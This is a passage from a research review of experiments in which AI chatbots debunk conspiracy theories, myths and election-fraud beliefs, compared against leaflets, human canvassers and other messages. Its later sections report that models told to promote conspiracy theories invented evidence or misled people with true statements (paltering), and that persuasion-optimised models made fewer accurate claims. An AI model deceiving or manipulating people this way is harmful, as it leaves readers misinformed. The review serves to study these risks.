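About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight afterwards, and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so most of the fall remained. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49 per cent of the effect relative to the control group remained, largely because belief had also drifted down in that group.

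Feelings towards Jews did not change overall, but they improved by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view. In a direct comparison a month later, the groups no longer differed significantly in those feelings, but they still did in belief. As with fact-checks, correcting a claim changed belief more than the attitude behind it.

Beliefs about the 2020 US presidential election moved less. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues describe two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 vote. One version of the AI answered each person's claims with information. Another also had a summary of the person's values and tried to build its arguments around them. The comparison groups talked about cats and dogs, or talked with an AI that denied the fraud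 claim but was told not to give reasons.

The information version lowered people's confidence in their own fraud claims by 4.4 points more than the pet debate and by 4.1 to 4.6 points more than the bare denial. The values version did slightly worse than the information version, although the difference could easily be chance. According to the abstract, both versions beat the comparison groups, but in the supplementary tables the values version was not reliably better than a bare denial once the researchers adjusted for making several comparisons.

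The supplement also includes models in which the size of the effect did not depend on how strongly people had believed in fraud at the start. This casts doubt on the abstract's claim that the firmest believers changed the most. Neither version detectably changed people's confidence that officials would count the votes fairly in 2024, so people could apparently become less sure of a story about fraud in the last election without expecting the next one to be fairer.

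In the 2024 study, people who named election fraud as their theory changed by 10.6 points, more than twice as much as in the later experiments. Those experiments included only Republicans and took place before another election with Trump on the ballot, either of which might explain the smaller effect. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, was even less successful. Most of its participants ended with views indistinguishable from those they started with, and the model sometimes made unsupported claims, which made it harder for people to trust it.

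Correcting such beliefs may not require conversation. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) tested an intensive training course just before the 2024 election. The course took people through a large amount of politically balanced evidence, whereas earlier attempts had typically offered a brief correction. As its title indicates, the gain was substantial and lasted. If so, the earlier corrections may have failed because they were too short, rather than because they lacked dialogue.

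### Dialogue compared with something to read

Comparing a debunking dialogue with an unrelated chat shows whether the dialogue has any effect. But a school or health agency can already hand out a leaflet, so the dialogue is worth having only if it works better than the leaflet or reaches people who would not read one.

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) compared talking with an AI to reading a textbook-style passage. Their 375 participants each believed a myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. After all of them had explained why they believed their myth, a third discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds. Another third read a passage about the same myth, about as long as the dialogue, and the rest had an unrelated chat.

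Average belief afterwards was 50.7 in the debunking group, 61.5 in the textbook group and 85.9 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the textbook passage lowered belief about 70% as much as the dialogue did. The passage was a weak comparison in some respects, since it addressed the myth indirectly, in the style of a scientific overview, and could not respond to the reader's reasons. A direct refutation might have come closer to the dialogue's effect.

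The table shows how much more belief fell, in points out of 100, immediately after a debunking dialogue than after each alternative. The election fraud results are from the information version.

| False belief | Participants | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with another message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot behind the 2024 Trump shooting | 472 | 7.0 | 5.6 (fact sheet) |
| Plot behind Charlie Kirk's murder | 1,042 | 7.5 | 6.5 (fact sheet) |
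| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1,224 | 13.1 | 9.3 (warning) |
| Fraud in the 2020 US election | 1,802 | 4.4 | 4.1 to 4.6 (denial without reasons) |
| Myths about psychology | 375 | 36.6 | 9.8 (textbook passage) |

Psychology myths were far easier to correct than conspiracy theories. Corbett and Tangen suggest that the myths are isolated errors picked up from popular culture, whereas conspiracy theories are connected to one another and form part of a person's outlook. Consistent with this, correcting one myth did not change belief in the others.

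The figures also suggest that reading can work nearly as well as talking when the text addresses the reader's specific belief. The textbook passage dealt with the myth that the reader believed, and it had most of the dialogue's effect. The fact sheets about the shootings covered the event in general, whatever the reader's theory, and had less than a fifth of the dialogue's effect. Much of the benefit of a conversation may therefore come from giving people information that addresses their own belief, which a well-chosen text can also do.

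Corbett and Tangen's experiment was too small to tell whether the dialogue's advantage over the textbook passage had faded after two months. Among people who completed every survey, the dialogue group averaged 9.9 points below the textbook group straight after the session and 9.4 points below it two months later. The adjusted estimate at two months was 8.1 points, with a plausible range from 17.3 points in the dialogue's favour to 1.1 in the textbook's. The advantage was no longer statistically significant, and Corbett and Tangen write that the two groups had converged, but the averages hardly support this.

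The control group's average did fall, from 89 before the unrelated chat to 75 two months later, though nobody had tried to correct these people's belief. The likely cause is regression to the mean, because the survey followed whichever myth each person had rated highest. Both corrections looked weaker after two months partly because the control group's average had moved towards those of the corrected groups.

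Two other lines of research found no advantage for dialogue. Sacha Altay and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot that argued that genetically modified food is safe, and found it no more persuasive than a list of the same arguments. The chatbot predated today's language models and offered prepared answers for people to choose from, so it could not respond to an unusual objection.

A newer trial tested whether GPT-4o could make parents more willing to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The 1,297 parents, from the United States, Canada and Britain, either chatted with GPT-4o for three minutes, spent at least three minutes on their government's written material, or received nothing. The written material raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating their child by 13.5 points out of 100 compared with no message, according to the medical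 news site ReachMD. Neither the persuasive version of the chatbot nor a shorter, more conversational one did better than the written material. After 45 days, only the written material still had an effect. No group reported more vaccinations than the others.

The trial's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". Both versions of the chatbot would have looked successful if judged against no message.

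*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial that randomly assigned 180 school classes in China, with 2,671 parents, to two weeks with a vaccine chatbot or to usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1 per cent of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of those given usual care. This result is important because few experiments on AI dialogue have shown any effect on behaviour. But parents in the control group received nothing extra, and a good leaflet or a reminder from the school might have worked as well.

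Leaflets may work better for vaccines than for conspiracy theories. Health agencies have heard the common worries about vaccines many times and can answer them in advance, but no agency could prepare for hundreds of antisemitic claims each made by only one person. Also, many parents who delay a vaccine have no false belief for a better rebuttal to correct. They may be undecided, short of money or waiting until the child is older. The HPV chats were also less than half as long as those about conspiracy theories.

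### Who still believes, and who would agree to talk

Most people in the conspiracy experiments still believed their theory afterwards. In the first 2024 experiment, 27.4 per cent of the debunking group ended below 50, meaning they thought their theory more likely false than true, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. That is a large difference for an eight-minute conversation, but someone whose belief falls by 20 per cent, from 90 to 72, may well vote, post and argue much as before.

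The experiments also measure each person's belief with a single question at each point in time, so individual changes are hard to interpret. Some of the people who crossed the midpoint will have done so by chance, so their share needs to be compared with the control group's 2.4 per cent.

Compliance remains possible in any study without an equivalent of the warning group. Costello and colleagues cite research that finds little sign of it in anonymous online surveys, and they think it implausible that people would still remember one or two months later what the researchers wanted. Their argument is persuasive about the researchers' wishes, but less so about people who remember their own last answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

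Nearly all the participants were Americans who answer online surveys for money. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to people active in conspiracy groups. Paid survey-takers are used to reading what researchers give them, and they get paid only if they finish. Even so, in the first election experiment, 15 per cent of those assigned to chat with the information version dropped out, compared with 7 per cent of those who chatted with the AI that gave no reasons.

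Outside a study, people would have to choose to have the conversation, and believers who expect to be lied to have little reason to start one. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI and public institutions, and many conspiracy theorists trust neither. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, with 955 participants, that the effect also appears when people think they are talking to a human, so trust in AI cannot fully explain it.

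The researchers have put their system online as DebunkBot. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026) reports that some teachers have used it in lessons on critical thinking, and recommends it to people who want to check their own blind spots. The students and these other users probably include fewer committed believers than the experiments did.

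Rabb and colleagues propose building such dialogues into search engines and social media, or having people whom believers trust recommend them. They also warn that believers may think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy, and suggest publishing its instructions so that anyone can check its purpose. People have good reason to check, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model with different instructions can also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

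## Experiments that remove one feature of the dialogue at a time

An AI that argues against a conspiracy theory supplies facts, but it also writes fluently and at length, stays polite, and may seem neutral because it is a machine. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one of these features at a time and checked whether belief in the conspiracy theory still fell as much.

In the first experiment, with 1,290 believers, one group had the standard dialogue from the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 responds over three rounds to the evidence a person gives for their belief. Seven other groups went through the same procedure with one change each. The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, compared the dialogue with a single message and with an unrelated chat. The table gives the average fall in belief, in points out of 100.

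| Experiment | Version | People | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI gives shorter replies | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| 1 | Rated statement omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
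| 1 | Participants rate their belief before elaborating on it | 137 | 10.3 |
| 1 | AI persuades without facts or argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 |

### Persuading without facts

Only one change clearly weakened the effect: telling the model to persuade people that their theory was false, but forbidding it to use counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. The model still said it disagreed, but relied on analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91 per cent of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Among people whose belief rating began above 50, 5.7 per cent finished below 50, compared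 with 16.5 per cent after the standard dialogue.

Some of the 3.8-point fall is probably regression to the mean, since belief fell by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat in the second experiment. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves an effect of 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them. By this rough estimate, facts and arguments account for about three-quarters of the effect.

The prompt removed facts, sources and logic together, so the experiment cannot show which of them people need. One of the AI's arguments against a faked moon landing was that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years, which relies more on reasoning than on new information. Without facts, sources and logic, the model used stories and appeals to empathy. If these annoyed people, the comparison exaggerates the value of facts. A model that must avoid reasoning is also a poor test of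 how well a skilled storyteller could change people's minds.

Belief also fell more when the AI's first messages relied more on evidence. Costello and colleagues had another model rate the messages on 16 persuasive strategies, which they combined into five groups. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each standard deviation increase in facts and evidence, and by 3.2 points more for each standard deviation increase in sources and expert opinion. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because a theory with a lot of evidence against it may be easier both to rebut with facts and to give up. Socratic questioning was one of the 16 strategies, but it did not fit well into any of the five groups, so the analysis reveals little about it.

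Participants themselves gave similar reasons. Most whose belief weakened mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief did not change often complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

### What the other versions can rule out

Belief fell by 9.1 points even when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, which suggests that people don't lower their rating simply because a supposedly neutral machine disagrees with them. An AI instructed to give accurate information, but not instructed to persuade, did as well as the standard version with much less effort to build rapport. A designer can therefore be open about the AI's purpose and still expect a sizeable effect, which removes one reason to regard these conversations as manipulation.

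Two versions tested whether the rating method affected the results. In one, the rated statement left out the participant's own evidence. Belief still fell by 13.3 points, so people were probably not just conceding a detail. In the other, participants rated their belief before elaborating on their reasons. They started at 82.5, compared with 80.5 for those who rated it afterward. That difference could easily be due to chance, so writing out reasons probably created little doubt by itself here.

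These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences. Each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard dialogue's effect, so a feature responsible for a third of the effect would usually have gone unnoticed. When participants knew the AI's aim, for instance, belief plausibly fell by anywhere from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more than in the standard dialogue. Disclosure might therefore make no difference, or it might halve the effect. Costello and colleagues estimated that each version except the one without facts had at least a 97 per cent chance of keeping at least half the effect. The experiment therefore shows that evidence matters most, but other features might also contribute.

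The shorter replies cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its factual claims from 26 to 18, yet belief fell slightly further than in the standard dialogue. By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults talked with AIs about political issues, found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

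At that rate, eight or nine fewer claims should make the fall in belief about 2.6 points smaller. The plausible range for the fall with shorter replies runs from 1.5 points smaller than the standard one to 6.9 points larger, so a 2.6-point reduction looks unlikely, though the two teams counted claims differently. Perhaps conspiracy believers need the right counterevidence, such as a good explanation of the one photograph a belief rests on, more than they need a lot of it.

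### One message instead of a conversation

In the second experiment, some participants described their theory and evidence as usual, then read a single message responding to them, with no chance to reply. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message kept 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 per cent. The back-and-forth may therefore contribute nothing, or as much as two-fifths of the effect. Of those who received the single message, 0.8 per cent dropped out, compared with 5.1 per cent of those in the dialogue.

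The AI had read the person's reasons before it wrote anything, so its text was not like a leaflet. The experiment removed the conversation but kept some of the information a good listener would get from one.

Studies of political opinions disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation changed views 41 per cent more than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5. The same calculation for the conspiracy experiment gives about 28 per cent. A 200-word message has little room for facts, so the extra information in a conversation may explain part of the larger advantage in Hackenburg's study. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

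### How strong was the evidence?

If facts do most of the work, believers are responding to evidence at least roughly as probability theory recommends. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

If we treat the average ratings in the second experiment as probabilities, the rating of 80.5 before the dialogue gives odds of 0.805 ÷ 0.195, or about 4.1 to 1 in favour of the theory. The rating of 65.9 afterwards gives 0.659 ÷ 0.341, or about 1.9 to 1. The odds roughly halved, as they would if the AI's message were about twice as likely when the theory is false as when it is true. That is modest evidence, about as strong as the evidence from a single toss landing heads that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. A two-headed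 coin is twice as likely to land heads as a fair one.

The calculation is only an illustration, because a group average may not describe anyone in the group. If three-quarters of people stayed at 80.5 and the rest dropped to 22, the average would still be about 65.9. Most people would then have given the message no weight, while the rest would have treated it as nearly 15 times as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. People did respond very differently. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 15.6 before the standard dialogue to 24.6 afterwards, though it started low partly because the study admitted only people with ratings of 50 or higher.

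Ratings are also not exactly probabilities, because a person who chooses 100 on a slider may only mean "very sure". Under Bayes' rule, no ordinary evidence could move someone who is 100 per cent certain. Ratings fell after the unrelated chat too, so some of the fall would have happened without any message.

Bayes' rule helps explain why disclosure might matter little. If an AI has instructions to argue against a theory, the fact that it does so is no evidence that the theory is false, because it would do so whether or not the theory was true. But a fact it cites can still be evidence if people can check it. For example, someone who suspects the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave can look up whether a rod along its top edge held it out, as the AI said.

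### Who changed more

The dialogue worked better on people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people, and found that the effect grew by about 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. But trust doesn't seem to be necessary, since belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

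Open-minded people also changed more. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence changes. Participants answered the questions measuring this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have called themselves open-minded because they had just changed their minds. This seems unlikely to explain much, since those who had the debunking dialogue did not rate themselves as more open-minded than the control group did.

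Having friends or family who shared the belief made no clear difference to how well the dialogue worked. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement around them, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. However, these participants did not talk with friends or family during the experiment, and the study did not test whether the change would last once they did.

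People who said they had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as everyone else. Familiar points should have persuaded them less, so the AI may have offered better or more specific ones. People who thought the earlier counterarguments were weak changed their minds somewhat less.

### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o about a false or poorly supported belief. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Neither change made a detectable difference to how much belief fell. The drop was about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience.

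The label "expert" was imperfect because it does not explicitly mean a human. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of the expert group wrote as if their partner was human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Dropout was heavy, at 47.5 per cent in the expert group and 42.7 per cent in the AI group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

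A newer experiment found that it did matter whether the debunker was labelled as human or AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in the United States and Britain who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. All the debunking came from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, but some participants thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Delays and occasional spelling mistakes supported the deception. Belief fell by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a human, compared with 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

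However, the researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 180. They removed nobody from the AI group for a comparable reason. The people who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting in general. If none of the 87 changed their belief, including them would make the group's average fall about 9 points, much closer to the AI group's 7.

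Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that opinions of AI may have worsened since the earlier study. The exclusions are at least as plausible an explanation. For written policy messages, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labeling a message as human-written added about one point to a shift of nearly ten points, and that added point could be due to chance.

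People do respond to a direct attack on the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side, next to a photograph of OpenAI's founder with a politician from that party. The warning made the correction 28 per cent less effective, and people who had seen it wrote more and argued more. Most of the correction's effect remained, which suggests that the source matters, but less than the content.

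### Why arguments failed on the doorstep

These results seem to contradict the deep canvassing trial, in which arguments without stories had no detectable effect on views about immigrants. One explanation is that the trial measured attitudes rather than factual beliefs.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of conversation with an AI. One corrected misconceptions about refugees, and the other led participants through a first-person role-play designed to make them see a refugee's perspective. Among 554 people in the UK, role-play raised support for refugees by 9.7 points out of 100 compared with a neutral AI chat, while correction raised it by only 1.1, which could be chance. Among 250 people in Kenya, correction also worked, raising support by 6.9 points, compared with 12.6 for role-play. Neither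 kind of conversation changed participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as whether they saw them as a threat.

Facts can change attitudes as well as beliefs. In their 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasive strategies. The AI moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. It did worse than that when told to imitate deep canvassing. Opinions about taxes or transport often depend on what a policy would do, so facts can change them, whereas prejudice may depend less on any particular claim.

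"Facts" here means specific claims, which may be false. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to provide information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. So when a fact-filled argument changes people's beliefs, they have not necessarily learned something true.

The participants' starting beliefs may matter just as much. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments held a specific false belief, and the AI knew their reasons. Canvassers addressed common misconceptions, but some voters may not have held any of them, and a correction could not help those voters.

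The canvassers also used stock arguments, while the AI tailored its own. Research on political persuasion has found little sign that tailoring matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI details about a participant, sometimes including the reasons behind their view, this added only 0.43 points. But an AI without those details could still respond to what the person wrote during the conversation, so both versions were tailored to some extent. Familiar policy debates also have a limited stock of arguments, whereas conspiracy believers may bring up evidence that nobody has prepared for. *Just the Facts* did not test a generic message, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from tailoring.

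The canvassers in the immigration trial knew less than an AI and were new to this kind of work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AIs with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen and researched their policy issues. The AIs still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After many of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still had an advantage of 4.1 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

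The limited AI had the same knowledge as before but less room to use it. On familiar issues, the amount of information in a conversation seems to matter more than breadth of knowledge. Breadth should matter more for conspiracy theories, which are far more varied. Esther Boissin, who led the 955-person label study, argues in an interview with Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that a human with the same knowledge could probably do as well but would struggle to assemble it during the conversation. Canvassers knew their subject in advance, so having only five minutes explains their failure better than ignorance does.

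Finally, canvassers knocked on doors unannounced, while participants in the AI studies had signed up to take part. Human persuaders do better with volunteers. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved paid online participants by 6.9 points through text chat. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

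The researchers measured those results immediately after the conversation. When they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's from 12.9 to 1.9. Kalla and Broockman began their first survey four days after the canvassing, so they might have missed a brief effect of arguments. Refusals at the door do little to explain why arguments alone had such a small effect, since counting only voters who got as far as giving an opinion raises it from 0.02 to just 0.03 standard deviations.

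The setting cannot be the whole explanation either. The British participants in the refugee study had volunteered, and correcting their misconceptions still did not increase their support. In *Listen for a change?*, stories about an immigrant changed volunteers' views, much as they had changed voters' views at the door. The more likely explanations are the type of belief and whether participants held a specific error at the start. To test these, canvassers could use arguments alone with voters who hold a false belief about immigrants, such as overestimating how many there are, and then measure both that belief and support for the policy.

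## Experiments in which an AI argues for a false belief

In the debunking experiments, most of the available evidence supported the AI's position. If people change their minds because that evidence is good, an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory should persuade them far less. But it could do just as well by making up evidence if people respond to anything that sounds like evidence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The procedure was similar to the debunking experiments, but participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments,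 the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for its side.

Choosing people who were unsure makes the comparison fairer, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. However, the results may not apply to people with firm views. There was no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, but people who start near the middle of a scale should show little regression to the mean.

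### Equal success in both directions

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The average rating at the start was 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 814 people, used OpenAI's then-standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, and belief rose by 11.9 points, compared with a fall of 12.9 after debunking. Few people's beliefs changed as much as those of one participant, who began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after the model supplied invented evidence, then fell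 to 10 after a later conversation in which a model corrected the false claims.

People also liked the AI better when it promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, against 5.1 for the debunking AI. They found its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and considered it no more biased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment while the other AI supported it. The score for new information may be higher simply because people could not have already heard facts that the AI made up.

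The paper is inconsistent about these ratings, however. In its analysis of all four experiments together, the debunking AI scored slightly higher, at least in conversations where the model argued as instructed. The preference for the promoting AI is clear only in the first two experiments.

### Large shifts and later corrections

Although the average shifts were equal in the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 7 per cent in the promotion group. Promotion seems to have convinced many people that their theory might have some truth in it, while debunking convinced a smaller number to abandon theirs.

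This could mean that true arguments are better at changing people's minds completely, but part of the difference may come from the scale. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40. The average was 55, so the upper limit probably affected more people. The pattern appeared again in the fourth experiment, which used newer models.

Before leaving, everyone in the promotion group read that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked with another model that rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

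That is encouraging, but people who had only the debunking conversation finished 12.1 points below their starting level. People who were misled and then corrected therefore ended up about 6 points more convinced than people who were only debunked. In the second experiment, the gap was nearly 10 points. Participants also received the correction within minutes, along with an admission that the AI had been misleading them. Outside a study, people misled by an AI may not hear a correction for months, if ever.

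### Telling the model to use only true claims

The third experiment, with 818 people, used the standard GPT-4o again but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. The instructions required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6.

An AI with access to the web checked the models' claims. When the standard model promoted a theory, 22.8 per cent of its claims were clearly false without the new instruction and 5.9 per cent with it. When it debunked a theory, the figures were 4.5 and 4.0 per cent. The instruction made little difference to debunking because few of those claims had been false without it.

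Promotion became weaker partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations. Often it had begun setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points across this 15 per cent. In the other conversations, the model's effect was 64 per cent of what it had been in the second experiment. By a rough calculation, the overall effect would have been about 7.8 points if the model had always argued for the theory. Slightly more than half of the decline from 11.9 to 4.6 points therefore came from weaker arguments, and the rest from the model's failure to follow its instructions.

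The researchers recruited participants for the second and third experiments separately, so the comparison between those experiments is not randomised. The average age was 59 in one group and 48 in the other. The comparison between 4.6 and 11.0 is randomised, however, and it shows that the same model, under the same rule, persuaded people much better when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for one.

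An AI can mislead people using only true claims. To promote the chemtrail theory, for example, it could point out that the CIA ran mind-control experiments under the name MK-Ultra, that officials hid them for years, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. None of these facts shows that the trails behind airliners contain chemicals that control behaviour. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

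The model seems to have often paltered (misled people with true statements) even when it was free to lie. In the first experiment, only about a quarter of the promoting AI's claims were clearly false. In the 25% of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

### Four newer models

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. The companies' safeguards were in place, but the instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

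| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief | False claims among those supporting its assigned side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5 per cent of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent, so people who talked with it came away doubting the theory. The other three models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, and when told to debunk, they lowered it by 17.1 to 25.3 points. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o.

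Of the three models that complied with the request, Gemini made the highest proportion of false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result does not suggest that false claims persuade better than true ones.

GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions. Whether a model resists seems to depend on the company and the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Claude readily promotes conspiracy theories, perhaps because its safeguards treat them as less dangerous than extremism.

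### What people would post

A person who half believes a theory does more harm by spreading it than by believing it privately. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it.

Debunking reduced the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. The proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points among people who talked with Claude, Grok or Gemini, and each of these increases could be due to chance. Debunking had lowered private belief about as much as promotion had raised it, so people seem to be more careful about what they publish than about what they believe. Even among participants whose belief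 had not moved in the AI's direction, debunking changed what they would share more than promotion did.

Costello and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers cannot explain this, because it would have affected ratings of belief just as much. That isn't certain, because writing a post in favour of a conspiracy theory for a researcher to read may feel more embarrassing than moving a slider. The posts were also imaginary. AI persuasion can change real behaviour. In their 2026 study comparing AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. But donating to a children's charity carries no risk of looking foolish, whereas posting in favour of a conspiracy theory does.

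### More claims, and fewer of them true

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers decided whether the model was allowed to lie. Two large studies of political persuasion, both published in December 2025, show that models also make false claims when their task is only to persuade.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from conversations about 707 British political issues. Overall, 81 per cent were accurate. The changes that made the AIs more persuasive, however, tended to make them less accurate:

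- Instructions to provide facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy, lowered the share of GPT-4.5's claims that were accurate from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment.
- The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade most, and sent that one. With open-source models, this moved opinions 2.3 points further and cut accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.
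- OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

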